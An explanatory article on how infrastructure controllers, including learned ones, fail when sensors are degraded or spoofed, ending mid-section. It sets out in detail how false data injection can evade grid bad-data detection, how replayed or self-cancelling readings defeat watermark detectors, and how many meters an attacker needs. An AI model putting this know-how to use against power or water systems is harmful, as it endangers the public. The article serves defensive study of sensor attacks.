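# AI-controlled machines in critical infrastructure: how they fail when sensors are degraded or spoofed

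## How machines that run infrastructure depend on their sensors

Critical infrastructure means the systems that supply vital services, such as power, water, transport and communications. For decades, automatic controllers have run large parts of it, switching pumps, opening valves and holding voltages steady based on measurements and rules that engineers wrote. More recently, operators have begun to use machine learning for some of these tasks. A physical AI system, which many researchers call embodied AI, is a machine or plant controller in which a learned model turns sensor readings into physical action. The model is a learned controller, meaning that its rule for choosing actions comes from training data rather than from engineers.

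Both kinds of controller depend on sensors to detect changes around them. Sensors are a pumping station's only evidence of how full its tank is, and a driverless car's only evidence of who is crossing the road. A false reading can therefore cause a wrong physical action that operators often cannot undo.

### Machines already in service

In *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, Compton (2026) counted 14 cities where Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless taxis. Hubbard (2026) reported 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

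Learned controllers also run parts of water and gas plants. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) reports that K-water, South Korea's public water company, has installed them in 43 treatment plants. The models were trained on one to three years of plant data. Every one to five minutes they take in measurements and set valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules across all eight treatment processes. To dose the chemical that makes dirt clump together, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity, then predicts a dose and applies it. Staff used to set that dose after a laboratory test, and took more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change. Shin works for K-water, so this is the operator's own account. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents directly control the removal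 of acid gas, according to Yokogawa (2025), the automation company that built the system. The agents learned by trial and error in a simulator before the company connected them to the plant.

Ships are at an earlier stage. The ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, with room for 500 people, makes four round trips a day in Japan's Seto Inland Sea. The ferry locates other vessels by radar and by the automatic identification system, a radio service on which ships broadcast their positions, according to The Japan News' *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026). A crew stays aboard to keep watch and respond to emergencies. The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes a harder case, a 173-metre cargo ship with retrofitted sensors on a route with fog, rough weather and many fishing boats. By late March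 2026 the Japanese transport ministry had cleared all four ships in the same project to sail commercially without human pilots under certain conditions, according to Nippon.com's *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* (2026). It is unclear from these reports how much of the navigation software learned from data, and some of it may be conventional automation.

Inspection is a less visible use of these machines. *Autonomy Offshore* (Reiner, 2026) reports that small uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles already survey pipelines, cables and offshore wind farms, though some of the boats are remotely controlled or follow a pre-programmed mission. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) also describes drones that examine transmission towers and robots that crawl through pipes and tunnels. It lists sensor degradation and poor visibility among the main vulnerabilities in inspecting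 water and communications assets.

### Systems that act and systems that advise

Much of the AI in industrial plants monitors equipment or advises operators rather than controlling machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, groups typical uses by level of the plant. Near the machinery, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that flag anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state. At higher levels, models alert operators to failing equipment, predict maintenance needs and recommend settings. The agencies urge operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

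One plant can contain both systems that control equipment and systems that only give alerts or advice. In K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the autonomous operation system turns pumps on and off, while the maintenance system analyses vibration and only raises alerts. The energy system is harder to classify, because K-water describes it as suggesting operating plans but also lists pump control among its functions.

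When an AI system only gives advice, a person has the chance to check a false reading against a gauge or a colleague's report before acting. This protection weakens as operators come to rely on the AI. CISA warns that they may miss what it misses and lose the skill of running equipment by hand. When the system controls the equipment itself, the wrong command reaches the machinery before a person has checked it. Some tasks have to be automated because people are physically too slow, and Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing loads in a power grid within milliseconds.

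### Once round the control loop

A water tank might, for example, be 5 metres deep with a floor of 100 square metres. Customers draw 100 cubic metres an hour, and a pump delivers 200 when it runs. The controller starts the pump when the level falls to 2 metres and stops it when the level reaches 4.

The sensor measures the level. A state estimator, the program that combines readings with a model of the tank, turns the measurements into a best estimate of the state, meaning the quantities that describe the system at that moment. In this tank the state is a single number, the level. The controller compares the estimate with its two marks and issues a command. The actuator, here the pump, carries the command out. The plant, which is the engineer's word for whatever the controller controls, responds: the water rises or falls, the sensor measures the new level, and the loop begins again. If *h*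 is the level, *A* the floor area and *q* the flow in or out, then

dh/dt = (q_in − q_out) / A

With the pump on, the level rises by (200 − 100)/100, or 1 metre an hour. With the pump off, it falls at the same rate.

Suppose the sensor sticks at 3 metres while the tank is filling. The pump is set to stop at 4 metres, so it keeps running. After one hour the true level is 4 metres, and after two hours water spills over the rim. The operator's screen shows 3 metres the whole time, in the middle of the normal range, with the pump running as expected. A high-level alarm that uses the same sensor doesn't sound either. A separate float switch near the rim would stop the pump. An estimator that includes the pump's flow might also stop it, because the predicted level would rise while the reading stayed the same. Engineers call the gap between the reading and the prediction the residual, and many alarms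 trigger on it.

A constant offset does less harm than a stuck reading. If the sensor always reads half a metre too low, the pump stops at a true level of 4.5 metres instead of 4 and starts again at 2.5 instead of 2. Feedback still works, but it keeps the level half a metre too high. If the reading sticks, running or stopping the pump no longer changes it, so the control loop is open and the pump can't respond to the true level.

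The K-water plants have a very similar arrangement. According to Shin, a learned model sets the inlet valves using inputs that include the plant's inflow and outflow and the level of the clearwell, the tank that holds treated water.

### How a reading goes wrong

Information can be false or missing at several points in the loop, with or without an attacker. The table applies the standard terms to the tank.

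| Failure | Where it enters | Does anyone intend it? | Example in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor degradation | At the sensor, through noise, drift, dirt, weather or wear | No | Deposits on the gauge pull the reading down over weeks |
| Fault | At the sensor or its wiring, through breakage | No | The reading sticks at 3 metres |
| Jamming | Between the world and the sensor, as interference that drowns the signal | Usually | The gauge gives no usable reading |
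| Spoofing | Between the world and the sensor, as a counterfeit signal | Yes | The gauge picks up a false echo and reads a plausible 3 metres |
| False data injection | After the sensor, on the way to the controller or inside it | Yes | The gauge measures 4.5 metres and the controller receives 3 |
| Adversarial input | In the scene or signal, with its effect inside a learned model | Yes | A camera films the gauge correctly, but a pattern beside the dial makes the model read 3 |

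A fault is the abrupt form of degradation, though there is often no clear line between a fault and gradual degradation. Jamming and spoofing matter most for sensors that rely on weak signals from far away. The main examples are receivers for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, which supply both position and precise time.

Spoofing makes a sensor's recording false, whereas an adversarial input leaves the recording accurate but causes the system to misinterpret it. A better camera may therefore not help against adversarial inputs. In its survey of attacks, *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) associates spoofing and jamming with failed navigation and loss of awareness of the surroundings, and adversarial inputs with misread objects and traffic signs. Adversarial inputs work on learned models, so they can't affect a plain level gauge with no such model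 behind it. All the other failures in the table also affect conventional automation.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection can produce the same error in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser light. The data the controller receives may therefore not show whether the error was deliberate. An attacker, however, can choose when the error occurs and how large it is, and can repeat it.

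### Why random noise averages out and a chosen error does not

Suppose each reading of the tank's level is off by a random amount, typically 5 centimetres, and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, averaging *n* readings divides the typical error by the square root of *n*, so the average of a hundred readings is typically off by half a centimetre. If someone instead subtracts 50 centimetres from every reading, the average is 50 centimetres too low however many readings it includes.

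The difference between the effects of random and constant sensor errors grows when a machine calculates one quantity by adding up measurements of another. A drone without a satellite signal, for example, may estimate its position by summing its measured speed second by second. Random speed errors of 0.1 metres per second largely cancel if they are independent from one second to the next. After 100 seconds, they make the position estimate wrong by about 1 metre, compared with 10 metres for a constant error of the same size.

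Averaging does not remove an error that persists in one direction, and ordinary drift can cause such an error too. Technicians can correct drift by measuring it against a reference, but they cannot calibrate away an offset that an attacker changes at will. Like extra readings, extra sensors help if their errors are independent, so three gauges that err independently reduce the error. In a common-cause failure, one event makes all three gauges wrong together, and their readings agree with each other.

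Averaging also introduces a delay. When the level in a tank rises steadily, the average of the last hour's readings equals the level half an hour ago.

### What a false reading does to the machine

The tank overflows because its controller acts on a false state, correctly applying its rule to an incorrect level reading. Feng and colleagues describe crafted road markings that corrupt a car's lane detection, causing the car to steer off its path.

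A machine can also fail to act. If the gauge sticks at 4 metres just after the pump stops, the pump never starts again and the tank runs dry in four hours. An attacker who hides a real obstacle from a car's lidar can keep the car from braking. Sharma and Pursiainen call such failures errors of omission, and use "errors of commission" for cases where the system does something inappropriate. They count both among the most serious weaknesses of AI in infrastructure, ahead of outright malfunction.

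Stopping needlessly is often the safe mistake, but it can still cause harm. Feng and colleagues describe how a false laser signal creates a ghost object, the planner treats it as real, and the car brakes hard for no reason. Following traffic then has to react to a real stopped car. CISA warns that false alarms from AI in plants can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, who may then make errors. A waterworks that shuts down at every odd reading cannot supply its customers reliably.

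Oscillation occurs when corrections are late or the wrong size. With the half-hour delay from averaging, the tank's pump stops at a true level of 4.5 metres and starts at 1.5, so the level varies by 3 metres instead of the 2 the design allowed. With a full hour's delay, the water reaches the rim. A tank changes slowly and tolerates some error, but a drone corrects itself many times a second, and a false speed reading can make each correction larger than the last. Feng and colleagues cite work in which manipulated velocity readings made drones unstable and caused crashes.

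### Conventional and learned controllers

An engineer can work out what the tank's two-mark rule will do for every possible reading, and can add a line that stops the pump if the gauge shows an impossible level, such as minus 1 metre. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes early rule-based machines as limited in autonomy but structured and predictable. Newer systems learn a direct mapping from sensor input to action. Vision-language-action (VLA) models go furthest, using a single network to turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements.

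A neural network also produces an output for every input, but training only shapes its outputs for inputs like those in the training data. For example, a network might set a tank's inlet valve from the tank's level and flows. If the level gauge sticks at 3 metres while 100 cubic metres more flow in each hour than flow out, the readings contradict each other in a way that records from a healthy plant would never show. The network still returns a valve opening, probably in the usual range, with no sign that it is unreliable. Most networks that classify images have a related problem, because they convert their internal scores into shares that add up to one. They therefore divide all their confidence among the categories they were trained on, even when the picture shows none of them.

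Ma and colleagues argue that a machine's perception, planning and control modules rarely pass their uncertainty on to one another. The machine then continues when it should slow down or look again, and small errors grow as they pass repeatedly through these modules. This claim is a judgement based on a survey of many designs, and the survey gives no failure rate for it.

Conventional control is also vulnerable to bad sensors. The stuck gauge overfills the tank even under the simplest rule. A learned controller that takes in flows as well as level could in principle do better, provided its training included failed gauges. Yokogawa defines its kind of AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but its published results for Fadhili cover savings (10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam, about 5 per cent less power), steadier operation and fewer manual interventions, not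 false readings. CISA notes that learned models may also lose accuracy as a plant's data moves away from what they trained on, and an ageing sensor moves the data just as a new production process does.

Operators therefore tend to keep conventional safeguards around the machine-learning component. Yokogawa connected its agents to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions, and CISA asks for failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual control. These measures protect against a stuck gauge only if the protective system has its own gauge.

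## Proofs that some false readings cannot be detected

A second gauge can expose a false reading by disagreeing with the first. Similarly, power grid control centres collect far more measurements than they need to work out the state of the grid, and software checks whether the measurements agree. Researchers have proved that some false readings pass this check however far they are from the true values, and that replayed old readings can pass a similar check in a plant that runs steadily.

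These proofs concern conventional automation, but they also matter for learned controllers, because a learned controller that takes its inputs from an estimator fed false readings acts on the same false state estimate.

### How a control centre estimates the state of a grid

In a power grid, lines, generators and customers connect at junctions called buses. In the simplest model, the state of the grid is a list of voltage angles, one for each bus. The voltage in an alternating-current grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the angle measures how far a bus is ahead of a reference bus in that cycle. Power flows from buses that are ahead to buses that are behind. Meters measure the power on the lines and at the buses, and the estimator calculates the angles from those readings.

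Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write the relation between state and readings as

z = Hx + e

Here *x* is the list of *n* unknown states, *z* is the list of *m* meter readings and *e* is the meters' random error. *H* is a table of numbers with one row per meter, and it gives the reading each meter should show for any state. Its entries depend on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. There are usually more meters than states, so no single state fits every reading exactly. The estimator chooses the state that makes the squared gaps between readings and predictions as small as possible in total, after dividing each by the variance of its meter so that accurate meters count for more. This weighted least-squares estimate is

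x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where *W* holds one over each meter's variance on its diagonal.

The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. To turn it into a single score, the software divides each meter's residual by that meter's typical error, squares the results and adds them up. If the meters' errors are independent and normally distributed, the score follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, the number of spare measurements. The operator picks a threshold that scores from uncorrupted readings will rarely exceed, for example only 5 per cent of the time. A higher score raises an alarm. In the classic procedure, the software then removes the meter with the most suspicious residual and estimates again.

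A grid with three buses is small enough to check by hand. Bus three is the reference, so the only unknowns are the angles of buses one and two. Meter one measures the flow from bus one to bus three, meter two the flow from bus two to bus three, and meter three the flow from bus one to bus two. If the three lines are identical, the rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), in suitable units. Suppose the true angles are 0.10 and 0.04 and the readings contain no ordinary noise.

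| Case | Meter one | Meter two | Meter three | Estimated state | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | (0.10, 0.04) | 0 |
| Error of 0.03 on meter one | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.06 | (0.12, 0.05) | 0.017 |
| Errors of 0.03 on meters one and three | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.09 | (0.13, 0.04) | 0 |

If only meter one is wrong, the readings are inconsistent, because meters one and two imply that meter three should show 0.09 but it shows 0.06. With three equally accurate meters, the estimator spreads the discrepancy evenly and leaves a residual of (0.01, −0.01, −0.01). The residual's norm, the square root of the sum of its squares, is about 0.017. If each meter typically errs by 0.005, the score is 12, which exceeds the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84 for one spare measurement and triggers the alarm. If the meters typically err by 0.01, the same false reading scores only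 3 and does not trigger the alarm.

The alarm does not show which meter is bad, because all three residuals are the same size. Separate proofs address how many corrupted sensors a system can correct.

### Errors that fit the grid's equations

In the last row of the table, two meters are wrong and the residual is zero. The false readings are exactly what honest meters would show if the first angle really were 0.13. Liu and colleagues proved that this works in any grid that the linear model describes. Suppose an attacker adds an error *a* to the readings, and *a* = *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*. The new estimate is

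x̂_bad = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack leaves the residual unchanged, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too. The estimate shifts by *c*, which the attacker can make as large as they like. In the toy grid, the errors (0.03, 0, 0.03) equal *H* times (0.03, 0), so the estimate of the first state shifts by 0.03 and the estimate of the second does not change.

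A stricter threshold does not help, because the attack adds nothing to the score. A learned detector given only these readings would face the same limit, because they match a state the grid could really be in. It would need further information, such as readings from a meter the attacker cannot reach or a record of which states are usual at that hour. Liu and colleagues cite work by Kosut and others that uses such prior knowledge of likely states.

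Liu and colleagues proved that a hidden error always exists if the attacker controls more meters than there are spare measurements. The toy grid has one spare measurement, so any two of its three meters are enough. For example, an attacker who controls meters one and two can raise both angles equally and leave the flow between them unchanged. Controlling a single meter in this grid is never enough to hide an error perfectly.

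In larger grids, an attacker who chooses the right meters can succeed with only a few, where the general rule would require hundreds. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. In the 300-bus system, 10 of the 1,122 meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen state. If the attacker didn't care which state was wrong, four meters were enough in every grid. Few meters are needed because most buses connect to only a few others, so most entries in *H* are zero and a change at one bus affects few meters. Changing ten chosen states at once, without disturbing the others, took between 55 and 140 meters in the 300-bus system.

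Evading detection is harder for attackers who cannot choose which meters they control. With control of a random 30 per cent of the meters, the chance that they could introduce an undetectable error was about 0.6 in the 300-bus system and 0.1 in the 118-bus system.

An attacker can also exploit the test's tolerance for ordinary measurement noise. The injected error then only has to fit the grid's equations approximately. In the toy grid with less accurate meters, a single false reading passed the test and moved the first state by 0.02. Liu and colleagues proved that when the attacker controls too few meters for an exact fit, the error in the state has an upper limit proportional to the amount of tolerance the attacker can use.

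The theorem shows which false readings the residual test can miss, but the attack is not easy to carry out. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has this information. The attacker must also change readings from meters that are often in protected substations. Liu and colleagues accept that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids. Experienced operators may also notice something odd. In the first version of the work, from 2009, Liu and colleagues warned that hidden errors could grow in later processing and have "catastrophic impacts". By 2011 they had concluded that the attacks posed no immediate threat to real grids.

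### Nonlinear models and partial knowledge

The linear model leaves out voltage levels and reactive power, the power that moves back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. A fuller model replaces *Hx* with a set of nonlinear functions, *h(x)*. An attacker can still, in principle, avoid detection by replacing readings that fit the true state *x* with readings that fit *x* + *c*. The difference between the two sets of readings is *Hc* in the linear model, whatever the state of the grid, but it depends on *x* in the nonlinear model, so the attacker has to know the grid's current state as well as its layout.

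Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) point out in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack on Power System State Estimation* that a nonlinear estimator will detect an error of the form *Hc* if *c* is large enough. However, they found that the attacker can work within one bounded part of the grid. The readings inside that area are enough to estimate its state, and the attacker can then calculate false readings that agree with everything outside it. The total load in the area has to stay the same, so the attack makes load appear to move from one bus to another.

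Later work has reduced how much an attacker needs to know. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) proposes a hidden attack that does not need the electrical properties of the lines. Instead, it uses readings from phasor measurement units inside the attacked area. These devices measure the grid at precisely synchronised moments, and the paper argues that their readings are easier to obtain than closely guarded network data. *Leveraging Convex Relaxation to Identify the Feasibility of Conducting AC False Data Injection Attack in Power Systems* (2025) still describes designing the best attack as a challenging nonlinear optimisation problem, with the same requirement that power in the attacked area must balance.

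Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested how well the nonlinear estimator in real control-centre software detects false readings calculated from a simplified linear model. The test used a virtual network of 14 substations. They targeted a line with a nominal value of 260 megawatts that was carrying only about 15 at the time. When they changed only that line's reading, the software missed errors of up to 20 megawatts but caught and removed those above 30. When they changed seven readings from five substations together, they shifted the line's reading by 150 megawatts without a bad-data alarm. At 200 megawatts, the estimator no longer found a solution.

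The nonlinear model therefore limited the size of a hidden error, but an error of more than half the line's nominal value and about ten times its actual flow still went undetected. The false data also affected contingency analysis, the part of the software that predicts what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. It gave 2 warnings before the attack and 27 at the largest hidden error. An operator who trusted those warnings might have acted to correct a problem that did not exist. Teixeira and colleagues assumed that the attacker had detailed knowledge of the network and access to several substations, and they changed the readings directly in the software's database.

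They also calculated how many readings an attacker would have to change to falsify each measurement without detection. About a third of the measurements required changing three or four readings, and another third required six to ten. The rest required more than 20 or were fully protected. Adding meters raised these numbers but did not make every measurement safe.

### From a false estimate to an overloaded line

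A wrong estimate can cause physical damage only when a person or a machine acts on it. In a power grid, this usually happens through dispatch, the regular calculation of how much each generator should produce. If the estimate shows spare capacity on a line that is already full, dispatch may send more power through it. Liang and colleagues simulated this on a 24-bus grid and found that moderate false shifts of load could overload lines.

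*N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause Physical Consequences* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a later study in which Sankar and Kosut took part, reached a more reassuring result. It used a synthetic model of the Texas grid with 2,000 buses and assumed that the operator followed the N-1 rule, under which the grid must be able to lose any single line or generator without overloading the rest. This rule leaves spare capacity on the lines. At peak load, the most heavily used component, a transformer, was at about 77 per cent of its rating. A simple model of dispatch, used to design an attack, predicted that the transformer would be overloaded, but the actual flow did not change. The transformer was not near any limit that the operator's dispatch software was enforcing, so making it appear to have more room did not cause the software to send more power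 through it.

Chu and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knew every detail of the operator's software. Even the worst attacks they found overloaded lines only after a component had failed, so the attacker would have to cause that failure physically. The attacker would also need to control a large portion of the measurements. The simulation used one synthetic grid and did not cover grids already short of capacity. It does show that proving an attack undetectable does little by itself to establish how much damage it would cause.

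### Replayed readings

A grid estimator of this kind examines one set of readings at a time. A plant controller can do more, because it knows what it commanded a moment ago and can predict the next reading. The standard linear model is

x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k

y_k = Cx_k + v_k

where *x_k* is the state at step *k*, *u_k* the command and *y_k* the sensor readings. *A* describes how the plant changes without commands, *B* how commands affect it and *C* what the sensors measure. The last terms, *w_k* and *v_k*, are random disturbances and sensor noise. A Kalman filter, the usual estimator for such a system, predicts each reading and corrects its estimate by a share of the residual. The chi-squared test then adds up the weighted squares of the recent residuals.

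In a replay attack, an attacker records the readings while the plant runs normally and later feeds the recording to the controller while the plant does something else. The attacker does not need to know *A*, *B* or *C*. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019) notes that real attackers have used replay. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the malware that struck Iranian uranium enrichment plants.

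The prediction seems as if it should expose a recording, since the commands are new and the readings are old. Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021), in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, set out why it often does not. When the replay begins, the estimate differs from the one the filter held at the same point of the original recording. At every step the filter corrects its estimate towards the recorded readings, and the controller issues commands based on that estimate. The initial difference is therefore multiplied at each step by

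𝒜 = (A + BL)(I − KC)

where *L* is the control rule, *K* sets the size of the filter's correction and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. If 𝒜 is stable, repeated multiplication shrinks the difference towards zero. With a factor of one half, for example, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. The filter has then fallen into step with the recording, and its residuals are the ones a healthy plant produced. The test raises alarms no more often than it does in normal running.

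If 𝒜 is unstable, the difference grows and the test detects any replay that lasts long enough. Even in a stable loop, the start of a replay can reveal it, because the readings may jump when the recorded ones replace the live ones. An attacker can make that jump smaller by waiting until the plant is in a state similar to the recorded one.

### Physical watermarks

A physical watermark is a small, secret random signal that the controller adds to its commands. Sensor readings from a healthy plant show the predicted response to the current watermark. Recorded readings lack that response because they were made under an earlier watermark.

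Suppose the water tank from earlier, with its floor of 100 square metres, has a variable-speed pump. Every six minutes the controller randomly adds or subtracts 10 cubic metres an hour from the pump's flow, which changes the level by 1 centimetre. The residual already scatters by about 5 centimetres, so a replay can't be detected from a single reading. But the controller can multiply each residual by the direction of the change, +1 or −1, and average the results. In normal running the average is close to zero, because the prediction already includes the watermark. During a replay it is close to −1 centimetre, because the prediction moves and the reading does not. After 400 readings, which take 40 hours, random scatter in the average is down to about a quarter of a centimetre and the replay stands out.

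A stronger watermark detects false readings sooner. If the controller varies the flow by 50 cubic metres an hour, the level moves 5 centimetres each time, and 16 readings taken over a little more than an hour and a half give the same certainty. This means constantly varying the pump's flow by a quarter of its usual 200 cubic metres an hour.

Watermarking systems differ in how they detect the missing response. The earliest designs keep the ordinary chi-squared test and rely on the watermark to raise the test's score. Dynamic watermarking also checks directly whether the residuals are correlated with the watermark, as in the tank. Earlier versions of it assumed that the plant's equations stay the same over time, but Porter and colleagues extended the method to systems whose equations change, such as a moving vehicle, and tested it on a simulated vehicle.

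Their guarantee applies only to attacks that continue indefinitely, as the number of readings in the test grows without bound. An attack that starts and stops may end before there is enough evidence to detect it. In the example with the weaker watermark, the tank could overflow or run dry many times in 40 hours.

### The trade between detection and control

The watermark disturbs the plant, and the same theory gives its price. Engineers often measure control performance by an average cost, *J*, which penalises both deviations from the target and heavy use of the actuators. If *Q* is the covariance of the watermark, meaning the size of its random variations and how they move together, Yaghooti and colleagues give the cost with a watermark as

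J′ = J + trace(MQ)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and *M* combines the penalty on the commands with the penalty on the movements they cause. The benefit appears in the chi-squared score. With *m* sensors and a window of *N* readings, the average score is *mN* in normal running. Under replay it rises towards

mN + 2N × trace(CᵀP⁻¹CU)

where *P* is the normal covariance of the residuals and *U* describes how strongly the watermark's effects build up in the estimate. *U* is proportional to *Q*. Doubling the variance of the watermark therefore doubles the extra cost and also doubles the extra score.

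For the same loss of control performance, some watermarks show up more clearly in the sensors than others. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, proved that the clearest watermark for a given loss usually puts all of its variation into one particular combination of commands. In a plant with several pumps and valves, this can mean moving some of them together in fixed proportions and leaving others alone.

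The controller needs an accurate model of the plant to find that combination. Liu, Mo and colleagues therefore designed a method that estimates the model from commands and readings while the plant runs, and adjusts the watermark as the estimates improve. They proved that the estimates converge on the true values. The method learns from data, but the model it learns is linear and has a fixed form, and the proof does not apply to a neural network.

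Frequent readings usually improve control, but Yaghooti and colleagues proved that the watermark's contribution to the score disappears as the interval between readings shrinks to zero. In their model, readings over shorter intervals are noisier, and the noise hides the response to the watermark. The result holds for a fixed number of readings in the test, so the test also covers less time when the interval is shorter. Very long intervals harm both control and detection. Yaghooti and colleagues recommend choosing the interval and the watermark together, and illustrate the method with a simulated hovering quadrotor drone.

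Liu, Mo and colleagues also describe an alternative from earlier research that avoids the loss of control performance. It transforms each sensor's output before transmission and reverses the transformation at the receiving end, so the commands do not change. This protects only the path between those two points, because a fake signal that reaches the sensor itself would go through the same transformation as a real one.

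### Attackers who can imitate the response

The watermark works because an ordinary replay attacker does not know how the plant should respond to it. An attacker who has a good model of the plant and can read the controller's commands in real time, including the watermark, can calculate the expected response and send that.

An attacker who controls part of the plant may not need to know the watermark. Suppose the attacker drains 50 cubic metres an hour from the tank through another valve, so that the true level falls half a metre an hour faster than it should. If the attacker also adds an offset to the gauge's readings that grows by half a metre an hour, the two effects cancel. The readings still include the real noise and the real response to the controller's current watermark, but they don't show the leak. If inflow and normal demand are in balance, a tank that starts at 3 metres is empty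 after six hours.

Porter and colleagues state that dynamic watermarking cannot detect zero-dynamics attacks, a group in which they include attacks that remove their own effects from the readings. Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues (2016) give a more general limit in *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems*. They measure how much the statistical distribution of the readings under attack differs from the distribution in normal running. This difference determines how quickly the best possible detector can reduce its false alarms as data accumulate while still catching the attack. When the difference is zero, the readings carry no information about the attack, so a learned detector with the same data could do no better than a chi-squared test. For some plants and attackers, the difference is zero whatever commands the operator chooses. A replay attack, by contrast, stays hidden only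 under certain control rules, and adding a watermark changes the rule.

Perfect cancellation requires almost complete knowledge of the plant, which Porter and colleagues consider difficult but not impossible for outsiders to obtain. If the tank's attacker believed the floor measured 110 square metres instead of 100, the correction would be too small by about 4.5 centimetres an hour. The reading would slowly drift from the prediction, and detectors that accumulate evidence over time are designed to find errors of this kind.

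## Proofs of how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

An alarm can detect a false reading without showing which sensor produced it, as in the three-meter grid where all the residuals were the same size. To keep working from the true state, a controller needs enough spare sensors to tell which readings to ignore. Researchers have proved how many it needs, but their proofs cover conventional estimators with an accurate model of the plant, not learned controllers.

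The simplest method is voting. Suppose three gauges measure a tank whose true level is 3 metres, and the controller uses the median, the middle of the three readings. If one gauge reads 9 metres, the average rises to 5 but the median is still 3. If two gauges both read 4.5 metres, the median is 4.5 and the correct gauge looks like the faulty one. Voting therefore requires at least 2*q* + 1 sensors to tolerate *q* corrupted ones. With only two gauges, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which gauge is faulty.

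Voting works only if the sensors measure the same quantity. Most machines measure several physically related quantities, such as position and speed, so one sensor's readings can partly check another's.

### Sensors that measure different quantities

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many corrupted sensors such a system can tolerate. They used the linear plant model without random noise:

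x_{t+1} = Ax_t

y_t = Cx_t + e_t

Here *e_t* is the error that the attacker adds to the readings. The model leaves out the controller's commands because their effect is known and can be subtracted. The errors can be of any size and follow any pattern, but they affect at most *q* sensors, and the affected sensors stay the same throughout. The estimator has to find the initial state without information about which sensors are affected. In the model, the initial state determines all the later ones.

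Take two different initial states and call the difference between them *z*. Some sensors would show different readings for the two states at some point, and others never would. Fawzi and colleagues proved that an estimator can correct every possible attack on *q* sensors if, and only if, every nonzero difference shows up in more than 2*q* sensors:

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^{T−1}z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

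where *supp* is the set of sensors with a nonzero entry, the bars count them, and *T* is the number of time steps. Without noise, it never helps to use more steps than there are numbers in the state.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose two states differ in the readings of only 2*q* sensors, which are split into two groups of *q*. The first group shows the readings the second state would produce, and the second group shows those the first state would produce. The remaining sensors show the same readings for either state. The data therefore fit both the first state with the first group corrupted and the second state with the second group corrupted, so no estimator can determine which state is true.

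Conversely, if the true readings for any two different states differ at more than 2*q* sensors, only one state can explain the data with at most *q* corrupted sensors. If two states could both explain it, their true readings would differ only at sensors in at least one of the two corrupted sets, which together contain at most 2*q* sensors.

An equivalent condition is that the system must stay observable after the removal of any 2*q* sensors, meaning that the remaining readings still determine the state. This is called 2*q*-sparse observability. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) shows that detecting an attack takes less redundancy, since the state only has to remain determined after the removal of any *q* sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) points out that the same arithmetic governs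 error-correcting codes. If valid messages always differ in at least three places, a receiver can correct one wrong symbol, but if some differ in only two, it can only detect the error.

No system can correct attacks on half its sensors or more. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems can correct attacks on any number below half, but "almost all" here means for almost all possible values of *A* and *C*. Real machines have many zeros in those tables, because a given sensor often carries no information about some part of the state. In a 14-bus grid they simulated, 34 of the 35 sensors measured power and only one measured a generator's rotor angle. The state can't be recovered without the angle sensor, so the system isn't guaranteed to tolerate even one corrupted sensor if the attacker can choose which one, although the general result would suggest it can tolerate 17.

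### A vehicle with position and speed sensors

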